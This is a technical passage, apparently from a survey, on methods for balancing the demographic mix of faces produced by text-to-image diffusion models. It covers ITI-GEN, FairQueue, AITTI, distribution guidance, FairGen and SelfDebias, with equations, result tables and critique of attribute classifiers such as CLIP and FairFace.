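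ITI-GEN trains its tokens by gradient descent to reduce a loss on labelled photographs, but it leaves the generator and the text encoder unchanged. During generation the tokens act like an added word, and without them the model behaves exactly as before. In that sense ITI-GEN is still a change to the prompt. The main practical difference is that nobody can type a learned vector or read it to see what it adds. An operator has to insert it at the text encoder's input, which a service that accepts only text doesn't allow.

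### Learning from differences between photographs

Zhang and colleagues rejected learning a token by moving the prompt's CLIP vector toward the vectors of the reference photographs. This is the obvious method, since CLIP gives matching pictures and captions similar vectors. But the prompt picked up everything in the photographs instead of just the attribute, and the generated images often deteriorated.

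They compare differences instead. For categories i and j of one attribute, the direction alignment loss is

L_dir = 1 − cos(ΔI, ΔP)

ΔI = mean E_img(photos of i) − mean E_img(photos of j)

ΔP = E_text(P_i) − E_text(P_j)

E_img and E_text are CLIP's image and text encoders. Subtracting one average from the other removes whatever the two sets of photographs have in common. If all the photographs are close-up portraits with plain backgrounds, those features cancel and the tokens don't have to describe them. With more than two categories, the program sums the loss over every pair, so six skin tones give 15 pairs.

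This loss only constrains the difference between prompts. Both could move far from any meaningful description of a person, as long as they moved together. Zhang and colleagues saw this happen and call it language drift. The semantic consistency loss prevents it by keeping each new prompt close to the original:

L_sem = max(0, λ − cos(E_text(P_k), E_text(T)))

The loss is zero once the similarity reaches λ, which is set to 0.8. The original prompt has the same average similarity to versions that name the 40 CelebA attributes in words. The learned tokens can therefore change the prompt's meaning about as much as an ordinary added phrase would without being penalized.

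Removing the semantic consistency loss raised FID from 60.38 to 77.78 with CelebA photographs as the reference set, which is worse than the unmodified model's 67.40. With two other reference sets, FID rose from 55.10 to 64.11 and from 51.83 to 62.69. Comparing results with and without the loss gives better evidence about image quality than comparing them with the unmodified model, because a more varied mix of people can lower FID on its own.

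### Data and cost

Zhang and colleagues used 25 reference images per category, taken from CelebA for 40 yes-or-no attributes, FairFace for nine age groups, and FAIR, a collection of computer-generated faces, for six skin tones. Each image needs a label only for the attribute being adjusted. Because the method averages each category separately, the reference set doesn't need to match the target mix, whereas in importance reweighting it does. The results for gender stayed close to balanced when the researchers varied the ratio of men to women in the reference set.

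Training one attribute takes about five minutes on a single Nvidia A4500 graphics card because, unlike the fine-tuning by Shen and colleagues, it only runs CLIP and never generates an image.

The dependence on CLIP also limits where the method applies. Tokens can be reused across generators that share a text encoder, but a generator with a different encoder needs new ones. The direction alignment loss requires an image encoder that shares a vector space with the text encoder, and T5, one of the two text encoders in FLUX.1, has no such image encoder.

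### Single-attribute results

The main experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and five prompts, each consisting of "a headshot of a" followed by "person", "professor", "doctor", "worker" or "firefighter". Zhang and colleagues generated 200 images per prompt for each attribute and classified them mainly with CLIP. The table gives the average KL divergence (maximum 0.693) from an even split.

| Attribute | Unmodified model | Plain words | ITI-GEN |
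|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.343 | 0.00001 | 0.000002 |
| Young | 0.578 | 0.027 | 0.0002 |
| Pale skin | 0.308 | 0.0028 | 0 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.375 | 0.371 | 0.0002 |
| Moustache | 0.111 | 0.241 | 0.0005 |
| Smiling | 0.134 | 0.0044 | 0.0025 |

The tokens offer no practical advantage over the words "man" and "woman" for gender, but they make a large difference for eyeglasses and moustaches. For eyeglasses, the unmodified model and plain-word prompts both have a KL divergence of about 0.37, which corresponds to a 90/10 split. KL divergence doesn't show the direction of a skew, and the two splits probably run in opposite directions, because the unmodified model mostly omits glasses and plain words mostly add them.

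A larger test covered all 40 CelebA attributes with the prompt "a headshot of a person". ITI-GEN scored better than plain words on 35 of them. The exceptions were mostly subtle facial features, such as narrow eyes and rosy cheeks, but the worst was necklaces, with a score of 0.495 for ITI-GEN and 0.059 for plain words (lower is better).

### The reproducibility study

*Reproducibility Study of "ITI-GEN"* (Gallo Fernández, Matișan and colleagues, 2024) repeated the ITI-GEN experiments with the published code. It confirmed that the method improves balance and image quality, works on landscapes as well as faces, and trains quickly, and that its tokens work with other prompts and a related generator. It did not confirm that the method scales to many attributes at once.

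Gallo Fernández and colleagues also tested a simpler alternative, the negative prompt, which replaces the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance. With "eyeglasses" as the negative prompt, each denoising step moves the image away from eyeglasses. This needs no training or reference photographs. The next table gives the KL divergences they measured on 208 images per attribute.

| Attribute | Plain words (CLIP labels) | Negative prompt (CLIP labels) | ITI-GEN (CLIP labels) | ITI-GEN (hand labels) |
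|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Young | 0 | 0 | 0.027 | 0.001 |
| Pale skin | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.001 | 0.0002 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.388 | 0 | 0.015 | 0 |
| Moustache | 0.159 | 0 | 0.281 | 0 |
| Grey hair | 0.366 | 0.00005 | 0.092 | 0.036 |

Negative prompts remove ITI-GEN's advantage on eyeglasses, its clearest success in the original paper. By CLIP's labels, they came closer to an even split than ITI-GEN on 31 of the 40 attributes and tied on two. These labels are unreliable, since they gave ITI-GEN a poor score on moustaches where human labels showed perfect balance. The study reports human labels only for ITI-GEN, so the exact margin is uncertain. Negative prompts also failed completely on "no beard", scoring 0.693, the worst possible result.

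Learned tokens are still most justified for attributes like skin tone, for which neither a positive nor a negative phrase exists. Gallo Fernández and colleagues recommend combining learned tokens with negative prompts. They appended learned tokens for age and skin tone, used a negative prompt for eyeglasses, and got a KL divergence close to zero.

Their measurements of image quality conflict. ITI-GEN had the best FID, at 54.86, compared with 65.08 for negative prompts and 70.55 for plain words. But in side-by-side comparisons, people preferred plain words to ITI-GEN in 52.2% of 714 comparisons and negative prompts to ITI-GEN in 56.6%. Only the preference for negative prompts is larger than chance variation would explain. The researchers suspect that ITI-GEN scored better on FID because its reference photographs came from CelebA, which resembles FFHQ, the dataset used to calculate FID.

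Two details limit what the study confirms. Most of its experiments used 200 reference photographs per category instead of 25, although a smaller visual check with 10, 25 and 50 gave good results. The researchers also found that when a training batch lacks photographs from some category, the published code switches to a loss that pulls the prompt directly toward the photographs, the approach the paper rejects. This rarely matters with two categories, but with nine age groups and batches of 16, about four in five random batches would lack at least one group.

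### What the tokens absorb from the photographs

Subtracting averages removes only what the categories share. If the men in the reference photographs wear ties and the women don't, ΔI contains the tie as well as the gender, and the loss trains the tokens to reproduce both. Zhang and colleagues noticed this effect when they applied skin-tone tokens to a fixed pose and the clothing changed too. They considered separating clothing from skin tone outside the scope of their paper.

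Gallo Fernández and colleagues found a more serious case: in their published samples, the tokens for "bald" produced only men and the tokens for "not bald" only women, probably because most of the bald people in the reference photographs were men. When the researchers combined the baldness and gender tokens, the generator did not produce bald women, although it could with a negative prompt. Despite this skew, the KL divergence for baldness, based on hand labels, was an almost perfect 0.0002, because the score measures only the attribute that the tokens are meant to balance.

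They tested this explanation with three reference sets for eyeglasses.

| People with eyeglasses | People without eyeglasses | Result when combined with gender tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Men and women | All four combinations appear |
| Men only | Women only | Requests for women with eyeglasses produce men |
| Men only | Men only | Eyeglasses and gender vary independently |

The all-male set works because gender is the same in both groups of images and cancels out. The set that pairs eyeglasses with men fails because gender differs between the groups as consistently as eyeglasses do. A reference set can therefore lack variety without causing harm, as long as other attributes don't vary with the target. This is hard to guarantee for skin tone, which may correlate with clothing, hair, lighting or age in any collection of photographs. An operator could balance skin tone perfectly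 but introduce a new stereotype about how people with darker skin dress, and would detect it only by checking the other attributes.

### Damage in the early denoising steps

Teo and colleagues studied another kind of failure, in which a moderate number of ITI-GEN's images showed several distorted faces, a vague cartoon or even a dog instead of a person. They suspected that the tokens had picked up unrelated differences between the reference images, such as pose and accessories. To test this against a reliable baseline, they chose attributes that ordinary text prompts already handle well, mainly smiling and high cheekbones.

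In CLIP's vector space, the direction between the learned prompts matched the direction between the two sets of photographs almost perfectly, but differed considerably from the direction between the plain-word prompts. So training met its objective, but that objective seems to have included more than smiling. Increasing the reference set from 200 to 2,000 photographs per category didn't help; FID for smiling was 88.6 before and 89.2 after. Random differences in pose would have averaged out in the larger set, so the mismatch must come from consistent differences between smiling and unsmiling people in CelebA, or from the way CLIP relates pictures to text.

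Next they examined how the tokens affect the U-Net. The prompt enters it through cross-attention, which calculates

M = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Q comes from the image features at each position, K comes from the prompt's vectors, and d is the length of the vectors in Q and K. The result is a map for each token showing where it influences the picture. The tokens' influences at each position add up to 1, so an unusual token also changes its neighbours' maps.

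Across 500 images per category, the maps for ITI-GEN differed from those for plain words. The word "smiling" acted mainly on the mouth, whereas the learned tokens acted across the face and background. Words with no visual content, such as "of" and "a", also became unusually active with ITI-GEN. Both differences appeared in the early denoising steps, when the picture's overall layout forms.

A prompt-switching experiment gives better evidence that the tokens cause the damage than the maps do, because attention would also scatter in a picture that had gone wrong for some other reason. When Teo and colleagues started with the learned tokens and then switched to plain words, the layout was already damaged and the final image stayed broken. In the reverse order, the layout was normal and the tokens added the smile correctly.

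Their remedy, FairQueue, follows from this result. It uses the original prompt without the learned tokens for the first 10 of 50 steps and ITI-GEN's prompt for the other 40. Because the tokens are used for fewer steps, FairQueue multiplies their attention maps by 10 to compensate. It needs no new training. The table shows the effect of each part on the smiling attribute, and lower is better for both scores.

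| Version | Fairness discrepancy | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt throughout | 0.211 | 76.9 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.124 | 88.6 |
| ITI-GEN with amplified attention | 0.050 | 89.4 |
| Delayed tokens | 0.145 | 80.2 |
| Delayed tokens with amplified attention (FairQueue) | 0.069 | 80.0 |

Delaying the tokens restores image quality, and amplifying them restores balance. However, starting the tokens after step 10 made balance much worse, and amplifying them by more than 10 degraded the images.

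FairQueue helps with some attributes much more than others. For the last column of the next table, Teo and colleagues showed paid raters pairs of images and asked which image had better quality.

| Attribute | Fairness discrepancy, ITI-GEN | Fairness discrepancy, FairQueue | FID, ITI-GEN | FID, FairQueue | Raters preferring FairQueue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.124 | 0.069 | 88.6 | 80.0 | 98.7% |
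| High cheekbones | 0.318 | 0.005 | 86.4 | 79.7 | 97.3% |
| Gender | 0.006 | 0.006 | 78.9 | 78.3 | 67.0% |
| Age (young or old) | 0.013 | 0.016 | 82.9 | 75.3 | 62.0% |

The damage was worst on the two facial features the researchers had chosen to analyze. On gender and age, raters still preferred FairQueue, but by a much smaller margin, and balance didn't improve. For eyeglasses, balance got slightly worse, with the score rising from 0.014 to 0.025. Teo and colleagues also report that FairQueue's images stay closer to those from the original prompt, which is largely expected because both share the same first 10 steps. FairQueue reuses ITI-GEN's tokens, so it inherits the traits they have absorbed, and Teo and colleagues acknowledge that these can still change other features of the image.

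### One token for every category

With ITI-GEN, a program must choose a category for each image. In *AITTI*, Hou, Li and Loy (2024) tried to learn a single token that specifies no category, so that the starting noise determines who appears, as with the soft tokens of Shen and colleagues. The base model's weights again stay fixed.

A single token shared by all occupations worked poorly. It reduced the gender KL divergence from 0.440 to 0.272 in occupations that the generator mostly draws as female, but only from 0.517 to 0.415 in those it mostly draws as male. Hou and colleagues concluded that the token had mainly learned to add men. They therefore trained a small network that takes an occupation's vectors as input and produces a token for that occupation.

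The training images come from Stable Diffusion 1.5 itself, with 20 for each combination of 24 occupations and each category. Besides the usual denoising error, training minimises an anchor loss:

L_anchor = ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, inclusive prompt) − ε_θ(z_t, t, anchor prompt)‖²

Here z_t is the compressed image with noise added, and the anchor prompt names the training image's category, such as "a photo of a female firefighter". The loss is lowest when the model's prediction is an average of the "female" and "male" predictions, weighted by how likely each gender is given the noisy image. The weights are equal when the image is almost pure noise, but once a woman's face begins to form, nearly all the weight goes to "female". This is how one token can produce clear images of either gender instead of a blend.

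On 24 occupations that were not in the training set, AITTI lowered the average gender KL divergence from 0.358 to 0.130, about the score of a 75/25 split. ITI-GEN reached 0.008 in the same test. For age, AITTI scored 0.217, barely better than the unmodified model's 0.232, and ITI-GEN scored 0.156. ITI-GEN had scored 0.0002 for age in its own experiment, so that near-perfect result doesn't extend to every set of prompts. Hou and colleagues value AITTI's independence from named categories more than the exact balance of a quota. The journal version, *AITTI* (2025), appeared in the International Journal of Computer Vision.

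Several recent methods, including the CLIP-guided debiasing of Kim and colleagues, still change the prompt's vectors but don't learn tokens in advance. *FairImagen* (2025) alters the encoded prompt before it reaches the image generator. *Embedding Arithmetic* comes closest to ITI-GEN's design. It stores 14 average vectors, covering two genders, four racial categories and their eight combinations, then picks one according to the target distribution and adds it to the encoded prompt. In the paper's tests on FLUX.1-dev, it changes only the CLIP encoder's output, not T5's. Its categories all have names, so it doesn't replace learning from photographs for an attribute like a six-step skin-tone scale.

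## Steering the U-Net's internal features toward a target distribution

Parihar and colleagues presented distribution guidance in 2024 at CVPR, a computer-vision conference. The method adjusts the U-Net's h-space while denoising a batch of images. Unlike ITI-GEN, which adds tokens to the prompt before denoising begins, it does not alter the prompt. A small trained predictor estimates the batch's demographic mix at each denoising step, and the base model's weights stay unchanged.

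### The trouble with assigning a category to each image

The method adapts classifier guidance, an older way of steering diffusion models. A classifier f estimates, from the noisy image x_t, the probability that it belongs to category c. The sampler then shifts the noise prediction in the direction that raises this probability:

ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, t) − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ∇ log f(c | x_t, t)

To get 50 men in a batch of 100, a program can pick 50 images at random, guide them toward "male", and guide the rest toward "female". Parihar and colleagues call this sample guidance. Its weakness is that the images are almost pure noise in the first steps, so the classifier can't predict which gender each one will show. By the time it can, some faces have already taken shape, and the program may be guiding an image toward "male" when it clearly shows a woman's face.

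The researchers used P2, a diffusion model that takes no text input, to demonstrate the problem. P2 was pretrained on CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution set of celebrity portraits. They sorted images of women into four groups by distance from the decision boundary, where a gender classifier assigns equal probability to both categories, and guided them all toward "male". The two nearest groups changed easily, but the two farthest came out distorted and had a worse FID against real photos of men.

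Distribution guidance sets a target only for the batch as a whole. If the batch has too few men, the guidance can correct this by altering whichever images are easiest to change.

### One denoising step

At step t, the program does the following:

1. It passes a batch of N noisy images through the narrowing half of the U-Net, which gives the h-space features h⁽ⁱ⁾ for each image i.
2. The predictor converts each h⁽ⁱ⁾ into category probabilities p⁽ⁱ⁾.
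3. The program averages these probabilities over the batch to get p̂, the estimated demographic mix.
4. It measures the distance L between p̂ and the target p_ref, and moves the features in the direction that reduces it: h̃⁽ⁱ⁾ = h⁽ⁱ⁾ − γ · ∇L(p̂, p_ref). The gradient is taken with respect to h⁽ⁱ⁾, and γ is the guidance strength.
5. The widening half of the U-Net turns h̃⁽ⁱ⁾ into a noise prediction, which the sampler uses to produce the next, slightly cleaner image.

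L is the chi-square distance. For two categories, it is usually written as (p̂ − r)² / [r(1 − r)], where p̂ is now the estimated share of the first category and r is its target share.

The gradient explains why the easy images change first. With a linear predictor, the size of the step for image i is proportional to p⁽ⁱ⁾(1 − p⁽ⁱ⁾), which is largest at a probability of 0.5 and almost zero near 0 or 1. Sample guidance toward "male" uses the gradient of log p⁽ⁱ⁾, which is proportional to 1 − p⁽ⁱ⁾. In a batch of four with too few men, the relative steps would be:

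| Male probability | Distribution guidance | Sample guidance toward "male" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Distribution guidance moves the image at 0.40 twelve times as far as the one at 0.02. Sample guidance pushes hardest on the image at 0.02, the one most likely to end up distorted. Distribution guidance also takes smaller steps as the batch approaches its target, because every image's gradient contains the factor p̂ − r.

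However, four faces that each have a 50% male probability satisfy the loss's 50/50 target just as well as two clear men and two clear women. The fairness discrepancy also averages probabilities, so it wouldn't reveal a batch of ambiguous faces.

### Training the predictor

The predictor has to recognise an attribute in unfinished images, so it needs training features from every noise level. Parihar and colleagues took these features from 2,000 CelebA-HQ photographs per attribute. For gender and race, they used CLIP to rank photographs by similarity to a phrase such as "a male" and selected the 1,000 most similar and the 1,000 least similar. CLIP was inaccurate on eyeglasses, so they used the dataset's labels for that attribute.

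They then ran the sampler in reverse on each photograph, a procedure called DDIM inversion, and recorded the h-space features at 49 noise levels. For each level they trained a separate linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the features for each category. Training for one attribute took about eight minutes on a single graphics card.

A linear classifier is enough because the h-space separates these attributes well. The classifier averaged 92.1% accuracy across the denoising steps. A larger network with a hidden layer reached 95.2%, but it doubled the guidance time and had 200 million parameters instead of 3.2 million. When trained on only 500 photographs, the linear classifier still exceeded 90% accuracy at most steps. Guidance through the h-space was also seven times faster than through an image classifier, which has to pass its gradients back through a much larger network.

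Stable Diffusion 1.5 has a different U-Net, so it needed its own predictor. When the researchers trained one on the celebrity photographs, guidance was ineffective. They attribute this to differences between those photographs and the images Stable Diffusion generates. Their explanation is plausible because CelebA-HQ consists of closely cropped portraits, while a generated picture of a firefighter may show a whole person in uniform.

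They therefore trained the predictor on 10,000 images generated with the prompts "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female", using the prompts as labels. The predictor also worked on images of doctors and firefighters, which it had not been trained on. But like ITI-GEN's tokens, a predictor trained this way can pick up anything that differs consistently between the two sets of images, such as clothing or hair length.

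### Results on celebrity faces

The main experiments used P2 with a 50/50 target. The table shows the fairness discrepancy (FD) and FID for each attribute. Lower scores are better for both.

| Method | Gender FD | Gender FID | Race FD | Race FID | Eyeglasses FD | Eyeglasses FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided model | 0.178 | 54.59 | 0.334 | 60.01 | 0.251 | 75.21 |
| Image-classifier guidance | 0.193 | 52.10 | 0.377 | 93.42 | 0.189 | 64.55 |
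| Latent editing | 0.001 | 37.40 | 0.214 | 42.69 | 0.330 | 75.04 |
| Sample guidance | 0.113 | 51.46 | 0.184 | 56.53 | 0.118 | 57.63 |
| Distribution guidance | 0.049 | 50.27 | 0.113 | 52.38 | 0.014 | 51.78 |

On images that the evaluation classifier labelled confidently, gender was 3.5 percentage points off an even split with distribution guidance, down from 13, and race was 8 points off, down from 24. Distribution guidance beat sample guidance on every measure. Latent editing scored better on gender, but it produced the artefacts and collapsed faces described earlier and made the eyeglasses skew worse.

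The image-classifier baseline was at a disadvantage because its classifier needs more data than the h-space predictor but learned from the same 2,000 photographs. *Debiasing Diffusion Models via Score Guidance* (Tiwary, Verma and Prathosh, 2026) also lists a version trained on 30,000 photographs. Its discrepancy was 0.127 on gender and 0.051 on eyeglasses, still worse than distribution guidance, but its FID of 48.94 on gender was slightly better.

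The eyeglasses scores are harder to trust. A discrepancy of 0.251 would mean that about 32% of the unguided model's faces have glasses, yet Parihar and colleagues write that the model hardly generates any with glasses. An uncertain classifier could explain the mismatch, because it makes skewed output look more balanced.

All these tests divide an attribute into two categories. The preprint's results for three age groups and four racial categories repeat numbers from its results for pairs of attributes, so they can't serve as evidence. Tiwary and colleagues use the same numbers as baselines for their own method, which undermines their multi-category comparison too.

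Sample guidance seems to fail mainly because it assigns categories at random. Score guidance instead waits until the images have partly formed, estimates what each finished picture will look like, ranks the batch by similarity to a category such as "male", and assigns the top half to that category. It measures similarity either with CLIP and a text description or by distance to an average of eight example images. It then steers each image toward its assigned category by adjusting the h-space.

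With example images, score guidance reached a discrepancy of 0.001 on gender, 0.024 on race and 0.012 on eyeglasses, and had a better FID than distribution guidance on all three. The text version did better than distribution guidance on gender and race but much worse on eyeglasses, at 0.116. Score guidance also steers the images differently, so the assignment rule may not explain all of the improvement. Tiwary and colleagues also report noticeable artefacts from distribution guidance. However, their baseline scores exactly match those in the original paper, so their table is not an independent replication.

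### Skewed targets

An operator can change the target distribution without retraining the predictor. Parihar and colleagues tested targets of 80% men and 90% Black faces, both contrary to P2's usual output. The discrepancy from the target fell from 0.478 to 0.168 for gender and from 0.734 to 0.325 for race. They say the results closely follow the target, but the remaining discrepancies correspond to gaps of 12 percentage points for gender and 23 for race. If both results were below their targets, guidance produced about 68% men and 67% Black faces.

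The baseline scores in this test also conflict with the earlier ones. With two categories, the discrepancy from a known target determines the average male probability. The unguided model's score against the 50/50 target implies 37% men, while its score against the 80% target implies 46%. The same classifier can't have produced both figures from the same images.

Skewed targets are useful for filling gaps in other datasets. The researchers trained a race classifier on 10,000 photographs of white people and 1,000 of Black people, then added 9,000 generated images of Black people and trained it again. Its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 91.0% on Black women and from 70.3% to 90.7% on Black men, but fell by about two percentage points on white people. This use suits distribution guidance because it requires thousands of images and no individual image has to belong to a particular category.

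### Doctors and firefighters

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, distribution guidance balanced gender for three prompts. The table gives the fairness discrepancies that Tiwary and colleagues list for several methods. In the table, "fine-tuned tokens" refers to the version of the distributional alignment method that trains only prompt tokens.

| Method | "A photo of a person" | Doctor | Firefighter |
|---|---|---|---|
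| Unmodified model | 0.317 | 0.355 | 0.235 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.049 | 0.072 | 0.184 |
| Fine-tuned tokens | 0.116 | 0.015 | 0.059 |
| *Fair Diffusion* (2023) | 0.227 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| Sample guidance | 0.026 | 0.021 | 0.097 |
| Distribution guidance | 0.024 | 0.015 | 0.093 |
| Score guidance with example images | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.056 |

Distribution guidance was among the best methods for doctors but not for firefighters, where its score corresponds to a mix of about 57/43. *Fair Diffusion* uses a lookup table to identify prompts that need guidance, then guides each image with text, promoting one category and suppressing the other. It came within about 2.5 points of an even split on firefighters but did much worse on "a photo of a person", possibly because its table is built around concepts such as occupations.

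Sample guidance did almost as well as distribution guidance on all three prompts, and their FIDs differed by at most about one point. So the main argument for distribution guidance, that assigning categories in advance makes the images worse, has much less support on Stable Diffusion than on P2. This may be because the text prompt "a photo of a doctor" helps keep the image realistic while guidance changes the person, but the paper doesn't test this.

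The supplement extends the Stable Diffusion experiments to race and age. Distribution guidance lowered the racial discrepancy from 0.356 to 0.191 for doctors and from 0.423 to 0.186 for firefighters. The age discrepancy fell from 0.488 to 0.194. These results are much further from balance than those for gender.

### Batch size and requests for one image

The predictor estimates the demographic mix from one batch, so a small batch might give poor guidance. Batches from a balanced model still vary by chance. Making every batch of ten exactly even would mean changing 12% of the images on average, compared with 4% for batches of 100. Parihar and colleagues tested five batch sizes on gender.

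| Batch size | Fairness discrepancy | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.062 | 50.54 |
| 25 | 0.059 | 51.51 |
| 50 | 0.049 | 50.86 |
| 75 | 0.059 | 50.98 |
| 100 | 0.046 | 51.64 |

The researchers chose a batch size of 100, but batch size had only a small effect. Batches of ten were about 4.4 percentage points from an even split, compared with about 3.3 for batches of 100, and image quality was no worse in small batches. The score also got worse between batch sizes of 50 and 75, so some of the differences are probably chance. Tiwary and colleagues report that performance degrades with small batches, although their main results include no scores by batch size.

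Neither paper settles what happens when a user asks for one image. In a batch of one, p̂ is the probability for that image alone, and a 50/50 target is met when the predictor assigns equal probability to man and woman. The formula would therefore push every face toward androgyny. An operator could generate ten images and return one at random, but this would take ten times the compute. Combining requests from several users would take less, but they would have to use the same prompt, because a batch with mixed prompts can be balanced overall while the images for each occupation are skewed.

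The simplest solution is to choose the person's category at random and use sample guidance. On Stable Diffusion, this would probably reduce balance or quality only slightly, judging by the results for doctors and firefighters.

### A memory of earlier images

*FairGen* (Kang, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) also steers one image at a time, but it chooses each image's category based on what the system has already generated. If independent coin tosses decide the gender in each of 100 images, the share of women has a standard deviation of five percentage points. A system that always chooses the underrepresented gender can stay within one image of balance, as long as the guidance works every time.

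FairGen's memory groups similar prompts by their sentence vectors and stores the demographic mix of past images for each group. When a new prompt arrives, FairGen finds the nearest group and picks a demographic category that brings that group's mix closer to the target. Groups that are too broad could hide the skew of individual occupations.

The steering itself uses noise predictions instead of the h-space. A language model writes two versions of the user's prompt y, such as "a female computer programmer" and "a male computer programmer", here called K₁ and K₂. The combined prediction is

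ε̂ = m · ε_θ(x_t, y) + (1 − m) · I · [ε_θ(x_t, K₁) − ε_θ(x_t, K₂)]

where m is between 0 and 1, and I is +1 to steer toward the first category or −1 to steer toward the second. The subtraction removes whatever the two versions have in common, so the original prompt still controls most of the picture. But if "female" and "male" also change the person's race or clothing, those differences remain.

Kang and colleagues trained the language model in two stages. It first learned to write pairs of prompts in the right format. They then generated images from its prompts with Stable Diffusion 2, scored the images for balance and quality, and trained the language model to favor prompts from the better-scoring half. They did not change the image generator's weights. FairGen reduced gender bias in Stable Diffusion 2 by 68.5%. The paper also introduces a benchmark of 2,000 prompts in areas such as healthcare,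 finance and sport, many of which describe whole scenes. Existing methods did considerably worse on it than on simpler prompts.

### Finding groups without labels

*Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Vardhana, Lolla and Biswas, 2025) introduces SelfDebias, which uses nearly the same h-space update as distribution guidance but needs no attribute labels. The researchers generated 2,000 images from one prompt and recorded the h-space features during generation. Grouping these features directly didn't separate men from women, so they trained a small network to predict each finished image's CLIP vector from its h-space features. They then grouped similar images by clustering the predicted vectors.

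During generation, the program estimates the share of the batch in each cluster and adjusts the h-space to reduce the KL divergence between these shares and a set of target shares. The targets are equal for clusters at the same level and smaller for clusters split from a larger one.

With two clusters, which matched gender, SelfDebias reduced the fairness discrepancy on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.317 to 0.009, compared with a published score of 0.024 for distribution guidance. With more, finer clusters, SelfDebias did worse than distribution guidance on both race (0.237 versus 0.188) and age (0.272 versus 0.194), and its FID worsened from 72.37 to 87.08.

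Balancing the clusters doesn't guarantee balanced demographic groups. In one example, one of five clusters contained mostly men, another contained people with darker skin, and two were mixed. An operator who wanted half the images to show women could not directly request that with these clusters. Vardhana and colleagues acknowledge that clusters may not match concepts people recognise, and that the method can only balance things the model already generates.

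Comparisons with other methods are uncertain because published baselines disagree. Vardhana and colleagues reported a gender discrepancy of 0.028 for Unified Concept Editing, while Tiwary and colleagues reported 0.178. Both teams used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and reported the same score for the unmodified model.

SelfDebias can also handle subjects without predefined attributes. For "a peaceful moment", the number of images without people fell from 20 of 32 to 16 of 32. A difference of four images could easily be chance, so this example illustrates a possible use of the method but is weak evidence that it works.

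### Models without a U-Net

Neither distribution guidance nor SelfDebias can be applied directly to a diffusion transformer such as FLUX.1, which has no narrow middle layer. Parihar and colleagues tested only P2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5, and Vardhana and colleagues limit their method to models with a U-Net. A developer could attach a small predictor to one of the transformer's layers, but would first have to find a layer where it can detect the attribute and where changing the features changes the person without damaging the picture. FairGen's formula needs only noise predictions for different prompts, so it doesn't require a U-Net, but it adds two predictions to every denoising step.

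Luan, Ng and Ling (2026), in *Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion*, avoid both the h-space and a specially trained predictor. They add a small push U_t to the whole batch at each denoising step and search for the pushes that minimise

KL(p̂ ‖ p_target) + (ρ/2) ∫ ‖U_t‖² dt

Here p̂ is the demographic mix of the finished images, as measured by an ordinary attribute classifier, and ρ sets the penalty for large pushes, which helps keep the images realistic. The program generates the batch, measures its mix, works backward through every step to calculate how each push affected the result, and repeats with better pushes.

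This method classifies finished images, so it doesn't need to predict a person's gender from noise. However, it is computationally demanding because each round requires a complete generation and a backward pass. The backward pass also multiplies effects from step to step, much like the exact gradient that caused Shen and colleagues' first attempt at fine-tuning to fail. Luan and colleagues keep the search stable by limiting how much the pushes can change in each round. They report matching a range of targets more closely than their baselines did.

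Their equations also cover flow matching, a training method related to diffusion that Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 use. But they designed their technique for generators without text prompts, so someone would still have to test whether it works on a large text-to-image transformer.

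## Attribute classifiers and their categories

Every method in the four families depends on assigning faces to categories. A classifier may do this during training, or people may have done it years earlier when they labelled a dataset. Scoring the results usually requires a classifier too, so mistakes can affect both the training and the scores.

| Family | Source of the categories in training | Source of the scores |
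|---|---|---|
| Importance reweighting | The known mix of the reference set; the weighting classifier needs no gender or race labels | An attribute classifier |
| Fine-tuning toward a target | A loss from classifiers trained on CelebA (gender) or FairFace (race) | Separately trained classifiers |
| Inclusive tokens | Labelled images from CelebA, FairFace and FAIR | CLIP, FairFace classifiers, a skin-tone estimator and human checks |
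| Distribution guidance | Photographs sorted by CLIP or by dataset labels; for Stable Diffusion, the words of the prompt | An attribute classifier |

Reweighting and fine-tuning build labelling mistakes into the base model's weights. Inclusive tokens and distribution guidance leave those weights unchanged, so an operator can replace a faulty component and keep the generator. However, the evaluation scores may not reveal the mistake. ITI-GEN, for example, learns its tokens in CLIP's vector space and then uses CLIP to label most of the results. If CLIP links an attribute to the wrong visual feature, the tokens can encode the same link and still score well.

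### CelebA, FairFace and CLIP

CelebA holds about 200,000 photographs of celebrities with 40 yes-or-no labels each, including gender but not race. In *FairFace*, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) set out to correct the racial skew of such collections by gathering 108,501 faces, mostly from Flickr. They stopped sampling from the United States and Europe once they had enough white faces.

Three paid workers labelled the race, gender and age group of each face in FairFace, and the researchers kept a label if at least two workers agreed. If all three disagreed, three more workers labelled the image, and the researchers discarded it if the new workers couldn't agree either. FairFace therefore leaves out some of the faces that people find hardest to categorise, and a classifier trained on it has few examples of them to learn from.

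CLIP has no fixed categories. A developer writes descriptions such as "a headshot of a man" and "a headshot of a woman", and CLIP picks the one whose vector is most similar to the image's. *Evaluating CLIP* (2021) warns that CLIP always picks something, whatever the list contains. If the list has only two genders, for example, CLIP labels an androgynous face as a man or a woman. The study added labels such as "criminal" and "gorilla" to FairFace's categories, ran CLIP on 10,000 faces, and tabulated by race how often CLIP chose the added labels.

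Even some simple attributes are hard to divide into separate categories. CLIP handles negation badly, so for eyeglasses Zhang and colleagues used the descriptions "a headshot of a person with eyeglasses" and "a headshot of a person". The second description also fits people who wear glasses, so the two categories overlap.

### Error rates by group

Kärkkäinen and Joo trained the same kind of network on CelebA and on FairFace, then tested both versions on new photographs from Twitter, news outlets and protests. The table shows the percentage of faces whose gender each version labelled correctly.

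| Group | Men, trained on CelebA | Women, trained on CelebA | Men, trained on FairFace | Women, trained on FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 82.9 | 95.8 | 96.7 | 95.4 |
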